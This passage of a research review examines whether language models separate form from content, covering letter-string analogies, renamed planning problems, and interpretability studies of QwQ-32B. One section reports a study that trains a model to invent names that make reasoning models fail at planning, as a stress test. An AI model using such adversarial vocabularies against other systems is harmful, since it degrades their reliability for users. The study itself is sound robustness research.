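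In a separate test, the team asked the models which letter or symbol comes one or two places before or after another. The results suggest that trouble with positions doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy on the analogies for Claude 3.5 or GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 passed the position test about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies still fell by 22 points. GPT-4o did well on the position test in Latin and Greek, but its accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 points between those two alphabets. Trouble with positions explains Llama's results better, because Llama had trouble with symbols in both tests.

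The models had no difficulty with rules that only involve repeating a letter, whatever the alphabet, so the unfamiliar symbols were evidently not a problem in themselves. They struggled with rules that depend on the alphabet's order, especially moving back or moving forward by two.

Lewis and Mitchell found something similar in a different puzzle. It consists of a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a pattern, with one cell blank. They tested 301 people and two models on the usual version, on a version with the blank in a random cell, and on a version with symbols instead of digits:

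| | Usual version | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing the digits hardly affected the models, though the team left out patterns that depend on numerical order. Moving the blank lowered their scores by 33 points, even though GPT-4 correctly identified where the blank was in all nine positions. The new position requires no extra counting, so something else must explain the drop. In the usual version, the blank is the last cell, and a model can fill it by continuing the text.

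Counting therefore explains some of the models' errors, probably including many with a step of two, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### People under unfamiliar conventions

Adults and even eight-year-olds kept their accuracy on letter-string analogies when the alphabet changed. If people had also done worse, the same drop in a model would be poor evidence that it lacks a general method, unless people lack one too. The letter-string results mostly rule out this objection.

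There are exceptions. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's accuracy dropped substantially when problems combined a symbol alphabet with one generalisation. In the reply by Webb and colleagues, people did significantly worse with a step of two than with a step of one. Hodel and West found no such difference, perhaps because their participants got practice by doing all three sets of problems, while Webb and colleagues used separate groups.

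In the study with children, practice may also have raised people's scores, offsetting any difficulty added by a new alphabet. Everyone saw the same five rules in the same order in each alphabet, so they had already used each rule twice when they reached the symbols. The models could in principle learn from practice too, because each prompt included the earlier questions and answers. They generally did worse without this history.

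The letter-string studies support the conjecture by Wu and colleagues that people may cope with unfamiliar rules if they have enough time. Lewis and Mitchell's participants had one to two minutes per problem, and a new alphabet barely hurt their performance on the simple ones. None of these studies compares people given more time with people given less, so they don't show whether people do worse when rushed.

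The human results on shuffled alphabets also can't substitute for human results on the other changed conventions. For example, people would probably lose more accuracy in base 9 than in a shuffled alphabet, because adults have practised base-10 sums for years and would have to suppress answers they know by heart. With a printed alphabet, they only have to read the next letter off a list.

Content also affects how people reason about syllogisms and the card task, so a content effect in a model on these tasks is less surprising and is not evidence that it reasons worse than people do. But it is still evidence that the model doesn't fully separate form from content.

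### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Developmental psychologists constantly have to tell the two apart, because a child may fail a reasoning test by misunderstanding the instructions or forgetting part of the question.

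Webb and colleagues defend GPT-4 by arguing that counting is an extra demand that hides the ability the test is supposed to measure. They think researchers should remove such demands for models, as they do for young children and animals.

Almost any failure can be blamed on some extra demand, so this defence is convincing only if researchers can measure the demand separately and show that accuracy recovers when they remove it. Webb and colleagues did both for counting, although accuracy recovered on only some types of problem. The defence fails the first test for Claude 3.5, which could find neighbouring symbols but still got many of the analogies wrong.

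The distinction also applies to successes, because a model that has learned many familiar sequences can score high in the ordinary alphabet even if it has learned little about order in general.

Hodel and West go further and argue that comparisons with people can't settle what a model can do. Adults would outscore children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about new problems. Hodel and West use their human results only to show that the altered problems are reasonable.

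### Instructions, practice and working aids

None of these studies gave people and models fully equivalent instructions, practice and aids, as a fair comparison should. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people saw a solved example before they began, but the models' prompt contained none. This difference probably didn't hurt the models' performance, because every model did worse when the team tried a prompt that closely followed the human instructions, with a solved example and an explanation.

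Stevenson and colleagues matched the instructions more closely by giving the models the same wording they had spoken to the children. They also gave the models a solved example that the children did not get. But they limited each model answer to 10 tokens, which left no room to work through the problem in writing, while the children could look at the alphabet and think for as long as they liked.

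Scoring can also favour people over models. If c d becomes c e, a solver might conclude that the last letter always becomes e. Stevenson and colleagues counted answers based on this rule as errors. People hardly ever gave such answers, but GPT-4o did 13 percent of the time. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65 to 78 percent, compared with 89 percent for adults.

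Of the conditions tested so far, letting a model write out a chain of thought is probably the closest match to giving a person a minute or two to think. The model gets time and somewhere to keep intermediate results, without another program doing part of the work. GPT-4 did better with a chain of thought but remained well below people. Lewis and Mitchell did not try it, because the original claim was about models that answer simple prompts immediately. Their results test that claim fairly but probably underestimate what the same models could do with a chain of thought.

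### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results on shuffled alphabets for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it discusses letter strings. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but on matrix puzzles. A reasoning model can write out the position of every letter before it answers, so it might not need code.

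Small models have trouble with order even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that Qwen 3-4B and a Gemma model could mostly solve problems like a b c → a b d after two examples. The reverse rule, as in b c d → a c d, was harder. With two examples, Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6 percent of the time, although it always copied the final, unchanged letter. Text usually runs through the alphabet forwards, so it contains far more examples of finding the next letter than the previous one.

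## Planning problems with meaningless names

If every name in a problem is replaced but the rules stay the same, the problem is exactly as hard for any method that relies only on form. Several teams have done this with planning problems, where a program can check every answer. Ordinary language models used to solve almost none of the renamed problems. In the largest recent comparison, the best model solves nearly as many problems with meaningless names as with ordinary names, but it needs more reasoning for the renamed ones.

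### One action under two sets of names

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before you can use it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. In Blocksworld, a classic example, a hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks.

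In an obfuscated version called Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on" becomes "craves". Here is one action in both versions:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x |
| Preconditions | x is clear (nothing is on it), x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding x | pain x |
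| Becomes false | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony |

Suppose blocks a and b are both on the table and the goal is to have a on b. The plan is to pick up a and stack it on b. In the mystery version, the goal is "a craves b", and the plan is to attack a and then "overcome" a from b. If r is a renaming that never gives two things the same name, then

> plan P solves task T exactly when r(P) solves r(T)

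The shortest plan therefore has the same number of steps in both versions.

The idea of disguising a planning problem by changing its names comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who did this for a planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs did not depend on what the names meant. Deceptive disguises use real words with unrelated meanings, such as "attack", and randomised ones use strings of letters and digits.

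### Early failures

Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld tasks in plain English, without a worked example. It solved 210 with the ordinary names, 1 with deceptive names and none with random ones. GPT-3 had solved none of the 600 tasks with deceptive names in an earlier paper with the same title. In results later added to *PlanBench* (2022), the same group's test set, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 tasks with deceptive names and 12 with random ones. The group concluded that GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld came from pattern matching rather than reasoning.

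Some errors looked like answers to the familiar version of the problem. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model trained on planning problems but never on obfuscated ones. It tended to write ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of using the new names, and these actions often formed a workable sequence. This resembles giving the base-10 answer to a base-9 sum, except that here the model may have matched the renamed problem to Blocksworld.

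Reasoning models brought the first large improvement. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), one of OpenAI's o1 models solved 247 of 600 mystery tasks after seeing one worked example. It took an average of 82 seconds per task. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

### Larger tasks and newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test, which they extended in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Miconic, in which an elevator carries passengers between floors. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

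The models received each task in a formal planning language, with worked examples from two other domains. They had one attempt and no tools, and a validator program checked every plan. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and predicates (the properties and relations that describe a state, such as "on").

The team also ran three classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a plan. Renaming cannot affect these planners, so they provide a fixed baseline. The best, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks.

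| | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, the only one of these models without reasoning training, solved no tasks when the names were meaningless. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 percent of its solved tasks and stayed within three tasks of the best planner. The number of tasks a model solves with ordinary names doesn't predict very well how many it will lose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved about the same number of ordinary tasks, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than three times as many.

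Small differences may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and it's hard to see how removing the names could have helped. But it solved fewer tasks in the other seven domains, so its overall drop is probably real.

### When a model recognises the disguise

New tasks prevent a model from recalling a finished plan, but it can still recall how to solve problems of that kind. From Gemini 3.1 Pro's visible reasoning, Corrêa and colleagues found that the model consistently identified four of the renamed domains by their structure: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

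If Gemini 3.1 Pro coped with renaming only because it recognised familiar problems, its score should have fallen much further in the four domains it never identified. The paper's results for each domain make it possible to check. The table shows tasks solved before and after renaming, out of 180 in each group:

| | Domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Domains it never recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
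| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven tasks in each group. It solved 134 renamed tasks in domains it never identified, so recognizing the domains can't be the main reason for its high score.

Recognizing the problems may still have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 lost 41 percent of its solved tasks in the first group of domains and 17 percent in the second, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76 and 24 percent. Renaming evidently does more harm in the first group, at least in these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have had a similar loss there if it hadn't recognized the problems. The equal losses therefore rule out recall only as a complete explanation.

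What the model recalls also matters. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a well-known method that works for any number of blocks. To use this method on a renamed task, the model first had to match the form of the unfamiliar rules to Blocksworld. But if it could plan well only after making this match, its planning skill would still depend on familiar content.

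A better test would use newly invented domains, which a model could not have met in training under any names.

### Names chosen to mislead

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names that cause the most trouble. They trained a small model to invent vocabularies, rewarding it mainly when a reasoning model failed to solve the renamed task. A conventional solver confirmed that every task still had a solution. These are the success rates on Blocksworld without any extra help:

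| | Ordinary names | Random English words | Deceptive names | Names optimised to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

On a simpler task, in which an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, the optimised names reduced DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 83 to 14 percent. The names were designed to be a worst case, so the drop doesn't measure how much an ordinary change of names would matter. The optimised names also worked against o4-mini, even though the training had used only a DeepSeek model, so the weakness is evidently not limited to one model.

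Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what each misleading name stood for. In a task about walking to an object, it recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies that had usually made it fail. When they rewrote the tasks using its guesses, it solved most of them. In Blocksworld, the models still recovered a majority of the meanings, though somewhat fewer.

So the descriptions contained enough information for DeepSeek-R1 to understand them, but it often failed to use that information while planning. Translating the names first helped in much the same way that using code to turn a shuffled alphabet into numbers helped GPT-4.

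### Extra reasoning

Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. A procedure that ignored the meaning of names would take the same number of steps whatever the names were. By this stricter standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on content more than its loss of 14 tasks suggests. OpenAI's o1-preview showed a similar pattern with ciphers, using far more tokens on a rare shift than on rot-13 with about the same accuracy.

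A chain of thought can use more tokens without containing more steps, though. A random string usually takes several tokens, whereas a common word often takes one, so a model that listed the same actions and states would use more tokens with random strings. If it ran out of tokens, it could fail a task that it had reasoned about correctly.

Obadinma and Zhu used random English words as names, which largely avoids this problem, but DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld output was still 1.8 times as long as it was with ordinary names. Spelling out the names is therefore unlikely to explain all the extra length.

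Shorter output doesn't always mean that a task was easy. In the task about walking to an object, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 23 percent less and corrected itself less often with the optimised names than with ordinary ones, but its success rate fell from 97 to 29 percent. Length is therefore most informative for tasks that a model solves with both sets of names.

### Does renaming cost more on harder problems?

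Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tried to separate the difficulty of a problem's structure from the difficulty of interpreting its names. They defined structural difficulty as the number of actions in the shortest plan. Estimates from a classical planning heuristic, which ignores that actions can make facts false, had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with this number across three domains. The heuristic doesn't use the meanings of names.

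The team then gave Qwen 2.5-72B, which isn't a reasoning model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with increasing shares of the predicate and action names replaced by meaningless ones:

| Names replaced | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| All | 16 of 40 | 40.0% |

The model always attempted a plan. As more names were replaced, it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules didn't allow at that point. With only 40 tasks, the differences between neighbouring levels are unreliable, but the overall drop of 27.5 points is large. Even the fully renamed version may have contained a clue, because the sample prompt still includes the words "Blocks planning domain".

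This experiment shows that names matter when structural difficulty is constant. It doesn't show whether they matter more on harder problems, because Debnath and colleagues don't break down the results by plan length. Plan length also varied little, since the tasks came from a set of Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans had a median of 4 steps and a maximum of 10.

A separate comparison in the same paper shows why the same tasks should be used under both sets of names. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30 percent of a set of 40 ordinary tasks and 35 percent of an independently generated set of 40 renamed tasks. Taken alone, this would suggest that renaming does no harm.

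A related task provides some evidence about longer problems. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the formal rules of 35 games and a series of moves, and asked for the resulting state. The models only had to apply the rules, not find a plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was lower with placeholder names such as "term1" than with the original names, by 9 points after one move, 15 after five and 18 after ten.

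As with GPT-4's longer sums, the gap can grow even if each step doesn't become harder. Suppose a model has a 94 percent chance of getting each move right under the original names and a 90 percent chance under the new ones. The gap in fully correct answers would be 4 points after one move, 14 after five and 19 after ten. The results for five and ten moves are close to these figures, so a constant difference in accuracy per move could explain most of the growth.

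Corrêa and colleagues cover a much wider range of difficulty, but their tables count solved tasks by domain, not by size. Their Blocksworld tasks range from 5 to 477 blocks, so a drop from 34 solved tasks to 31 could mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle considerably fewer blocks. Success rates for each size, with and without the ordinary names, would show whether the drop in performance grows with the number of blocks.

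### What renaming controls

Renaming controls difficulty better than changing a convention does. Some of Wu and colleagues' variants, such as the one for SET, took extra steps. A renamed planning problem has the same possible states, the same choices at each step and the same shortest plan as the original, so a classical planner has exactly as much work to do. The same sequence of moves is also still correct, so renaming does not replace a well-practised procedure with a different one.

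Renaming doesn't make a problem harder for a planner, but it may make it harder for a general reasoner with limited memory, because ordinary names contain useful information. Anyone who reads "on the table" and "holding" knows at once that a block can't be both on the table and held. With meaningless names, you would have to work this out from the effects of the actions and remember what each name stands for. People would probably slow down too, and testing them on the same renamed tasks would give a standard for judging the models.

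How a model splits names into tokens is another possible problem. If the extra tokens were the main reason for the drop in accuracy, ordinary words with the wrong meanings should do less harm than random strings. Świechowski and colleagues found the opposite. These are the shares of game states that the models got exactly right after five moves:

| | Original names | Random strings | term1, term2, … | Unrelated words |
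|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Unrelated words hurt performance most in all four models, which suggests that a misleading meaning is worse than no meaning. The early planning results don't show this pattern. GPT-4 solved slightly more tasks with deceptive names than with random strings, but it solved so few of either that the difference is weak evidence.

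Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested directly whether tokenization affects how well models predict what a program does. They replaced familiar operators such as "+" with rare-script symbols that models split into several tokens. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy changed little when they used single-token symbols instead.

Neither experiment involved planning problems with hundreds of objects, where long names could add thousands of tokens to the prompt and the reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues could check the effect of name length by repeating their test with short, meaningless names. Using several sets of names would also show how much the results depend on the particular strings. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for QwQ-32B with 15 namings of Blocksworld.

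## How one reasoning model represents renamed actions

To solve a planning problem whose actions have meaningless names, a model has to work out what each name stands for. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They found that its activations for the same action under different names become more alike over several thousand tokens of reasoning. There is weaker evidence that this change helps the model solve the problem.

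### Twenty sets of names

The team used 300 Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks each. QwQ-32B solved 96 percent of them with the ordinary names and 35 percent with names from Mystery Blocksworld, such as "attack". It averaged about 3,600 tokens for the ordinary version and 16,200 for the renamed one.

The main experiments used 15 sets of names, and the team later tried five more. These are the results for half of the 20:

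| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
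| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for the "attack" set, 33 and 35 percent.)

All the versions have the same form, so the spread in scores is a content effect. The spread also makes a test with only one set of names a poor guide to the effect of renaming in general. With real words as replacements, QwQ-32B could have scored anywhere from 5 to 48 percent on such a test, and it averaged 25 percent over the 14 main sets of real words. The "attack" set, which many earlier studies used, was easier for this model than most of the other sets.

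Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names are hardest to reinterpret when they form a coherent story, such as gardening or a trial. An experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, is consistent with this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences built from pairs of words that were neighbours on a hidden ring or grid. When the words were unrelated, the model's activations for them gradually took on the hidden arrangement. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle remained the strongest pattern, and the new order appeared only weakly.

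Coherence can't be the whole explanation, because the cooking words did slightly better than average. Names that contradict their new meanings may also lower scores. In the "release" set, "grasp" means to put a block down, and a block with nothing on it is "occupied". In the set that scored 48 percent, a block with nothing on it is "unburdened" and an empty hand is "hollow". But "connect" and "disconnect" are reasonable names for stacking and unstacking, and that set tied for last place.

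The worst sets of real words hurt the model's performance far more than pronounceable nonsense such as "flixate", so a misleading meaning can be much worse than no meaning. But the model did better with five other sets of real words than with the nonsense. Some of the failures may have been unfinished attempts, because the team capped the output at 24,576 tokens and successful solutions to renamed puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000.

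QwQ-32B recognised the puzzles with random strings (first row) as Blocksworld, translated the strings into the ordinary actions and needed only about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version of the renamed puzzles was in the model's training data. The nonsense words are also meaningless but brought no such advantage, which supports this suspicion. The team saw no sign that the model recognised the puzzles under the other names, and left the random strings out of the analysis of activations.

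### Comparing an action under different names

The method has four steps:

1. At every 200th token of the model's reasoning, find the recent mentions of an action, such as "attack", and average the activations at those mentions over many puzzles.
2. Subtract the average over all four actions in the same set of names. This removes whatever the names have in common, such as a connection with gardening.
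3. Repeat this for every set of names, and average the results for each action. This gives one shared vector for picking up, another for stacking, and so on.
4. Use cosine similarity to compare the vectors for an action across sets of names, and with the shared vectors.

The vectors for the same action became more similar across names as the reasoning went on. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, roughly when the model usually stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. By then, the four actions formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, regardless of their names.

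The vectors for different actions became less alike, mostly because of the subtraction in the second step. It makes the four vectors in a set add up to zero, so if matching actions become more alike, the others must on average become less alike. The team instead takes the change as a sign that the model was actively distinguishing between the actions.

The vectors for ordinary action names such as "pick up" also changed during the reasoning. Early on, they had almost nothing in common with those from the renamed puzzles, but they became more similar as the model worked. QwQ-32B evidently developed this representation while working on the problem in both versions, even though the ordinary version used familiar names and was much easier.

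### A simpler explanation for similar activations

A word's activations also carry information about the surrounding text, which could produce some of this similarity without any understanding of the actions. The ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* makes this argument about Park and colleagues' grids. Language models contain attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and some of these heads copy it from each word to the next. Consecutive words in Park and colleagues' sequences are always neighbours on the grid, so each word's average activation becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours. One round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid.

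The article also reports that switching off other heads, which look up what followed a word earlier in the text, left the grid intact but reduced accuracy at predicting the next word from about 90 to 40 percent. An orderly pattern of activations was therefore not enough for the model to do the task well.

This explanation doesn't transfer directly to QwQ-32B, because the neighbouring names also differ between sets, but the sentence patterns are the same. In the renamed puzzles, "attack" is used with one block, while "overcome" is used with one block "from" another. That difference alone could help separate picking up and putting down from stacking and unstacking, and it may be why the vectors for stacking and unstacking are more like each other than like the other two. It can't separate stacking from unstacking, though the order of actions in a plan might. The similarity alone therefore can't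 show that the model has worked out what the actions do.

### Changing the activations

Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three kinds of steering experiment to find out whether the vectors matter for solving the puzzles. In the first, they gave the model a head start. They took vectors from 7,000 tokens into successful solutions and added them between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. At each mention of an action or a predicate, they set

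> new activation = ⅔ × current activation + ⅓ × added vector

and rescaled the result to the original length. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 14 sets of names, in percentage points. The added vectors came either from the same set of names or from the average over all the sets.

| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Shared vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
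| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

At layer 20, random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Three of the eight gains are statistically significant in one-tailed tests (p = 0.021 to 0.044), namely both gains at layer 20 and the gain for shared vectors at layer 40. None would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. The paper also reports gains of about 10 points for the "attack" names, but these come from whichever of the four layers worked best, so they are probably too high.

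The shared vectors did slightly better than the name-specific ones at every layer. If that difference is real, it suggests that the useful part of the vectors does not depend on particular names.

Two of the controls make the gains harder to interpret. In layers up to about the tenth, random noise also improved accuracy, perhaps because it disrupted the misleading meanings of the names. In a smaller exploratory test, the team gave each action a different action's vector, such as the stacking vector for picking up. From about layer 30 onwards, these mismatched vectors helped about as much as the correct ones, so the gain at layer 40 may depend little on which action each vector represents. Layer 20 provides better evidence that the vectors carry information about specific actions, because random vectors didn't help there and mismatched vectors generally lowered accuracy in the middle layers.

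In the second experiment, the team replaced the activations for the names between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with versions built from the shared vectors. The model did better when each action got its own shared vector than when the vectors were mixed up. It was still reasonably accurate when every action got the same vector, so it must have distinguished the actions in some other way, perhaps from the rules in the prompt or from the text it generated later.

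The third experiment subtracted the vectors instead of adding them. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower (standard error about 1.1) than when the team subtracted mismatched vectors. The other result, for a narrower range of layers, was a drop of 2.3 points.

These effects are far smaller than the 71-point gap between the ordinary names and the average set of replacement words. But small effects are expected, because each intervention covered only 1,000 or 2,000 tokens of a much longer chain of thought, and the model could form the vectors again afterwards. The experiments somewhat support the claim that the vectors help, but they can't show how much of the model's success depends on them. They also involved one model and one kind of puzzle, and nobody appears to have repeated them on another model.

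### The base model reads the same text

QwQ-32B was trained from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that solved 21 percent of the ordinary puzzles and none of those with the "attack" names. When Kharlapenko and colleagues had the base model read QwQ-32B's written reasoning, the base model's activations for the same action also became more alike across names, almost as quickly as QwQ-32B's did.

Reasoning training may therefore have taught the model to write the kind of text in which these representations develop. It doesn't seem to have created the ability to form them. The team found the same convergence in four other models, including a version of Qwen-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. That model solved only 8 percent of the puzzles with the "attack" names, so convergence alone doesn't ensure a correct plan.

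Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B from different stages of training, and trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from each model's activations. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, later training raised the accuracy of the models' written answers by up to 30 points, but it raised the classifiers' accuracy by only 2 points when they used activations from before the model began to write. The activations became more informative during the reasoning, mainly because of the meaning of the written text. Additional computation and differences between the models mattered less.

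The base model may also contain features that it can't use. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, computed a steering vector from a base model's activations. The vector made the corresponding reasoning model stop and reconsider its work, but had no such effect on the base model.

### Representing a new meaning without using it

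In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use the hidden arrangements that Park and colleagues had found in model activations. They gave four models without reasoning training a long walk through a grid or line of words, then examples of a rule, such as moving two places down, and asked them to apply the rule to a new word.

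All four models did poorly, with a best result of about 40 percent, although their activations reflected the arrangement of the words. Some scored above 75 percent on a small grid when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could often learn the rule. The activations for the words were also less organised in the examples than during the walk. The models seem to have formed a representation in one part of the text but failed to carry it over to another.

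Reasoning models did better, but not consistently. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models had some success when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. But when the prompt described the grid, the two Gemini models solved the problems almost perfectly. This resembles Obadinma and Zhu's finding that DeepSeek-R1 could often guess what misleading names stood for but did not use those meanings when planning.

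### Built during a problem or fixed in the network

A model's parameters don't change while it solves a puzzle, so the same network first treats "plant" as a word about gardening and later as a move with blocks. QwQ-32B seems to separate form from content to a degree that increases as it reasons. This may help explain why reasoning models do so much better with unfamiliar names, and why they need more tokens to handle them.

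Other research has found permanent mechanisms for handling abstract roles. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B infers simple abstract rules. Attention heads in the early layers convert words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that variable stands for.

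The two findings are compatible because a network can have a fixed mechanism for assigning roles and still need to read or write a lot of text before it assigns the right ones. Three words are enough to show each word's role in a pattern like A B A, but the role of an action name in Blocksworld depends on several preconditions and effects, and on how the action combines with others.

Whether a network learns such a mechanism seems to depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns of the form A B A or A B B. They swapped the internal vectors for the two roles and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the other rule would give. A high rate means the network uses abstract roles. The rate was zero for networks trained with 50 different words, 5 percent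 with 100 words, and nearly 100 percent with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95 percent.

In another test, Li and Webb gave some words a fixed role during training. When every word had a fixed role, the rate fell from 98 percent to almost zero, although the networks still solved new problems of the same kind. They had learned which words were usually A and which were usually B. Networks with a small vocabulary failed when the roles were reversed. The type of network mattered much less, and even simple networks without attention learned abstract roles from varied data. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, found that networks can also learn symbolic strategies for arithmetic when the meaning of every symbol changes between problems.

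These networks were trained from scratch on a single task, so the numbers don't apply to large language models. But the results are consistent with the suggestion that models mix validity with plausibility because the two usually occur together in ordinary text.

Representations that form in context can change again. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated true answers from false ones. During a role-play about spiritual energy, the direction reversed for questions on that topic, so that false answers were represented as true, but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had not written was enough to cause the reversal, just as giving the base model QwQ-32B's reasoning was enough to change its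 activations. The validity and plausibility directions in the syllogism studies come from a single position just before the answer, and they may not keep the same meaning throughout a long chain of thought.
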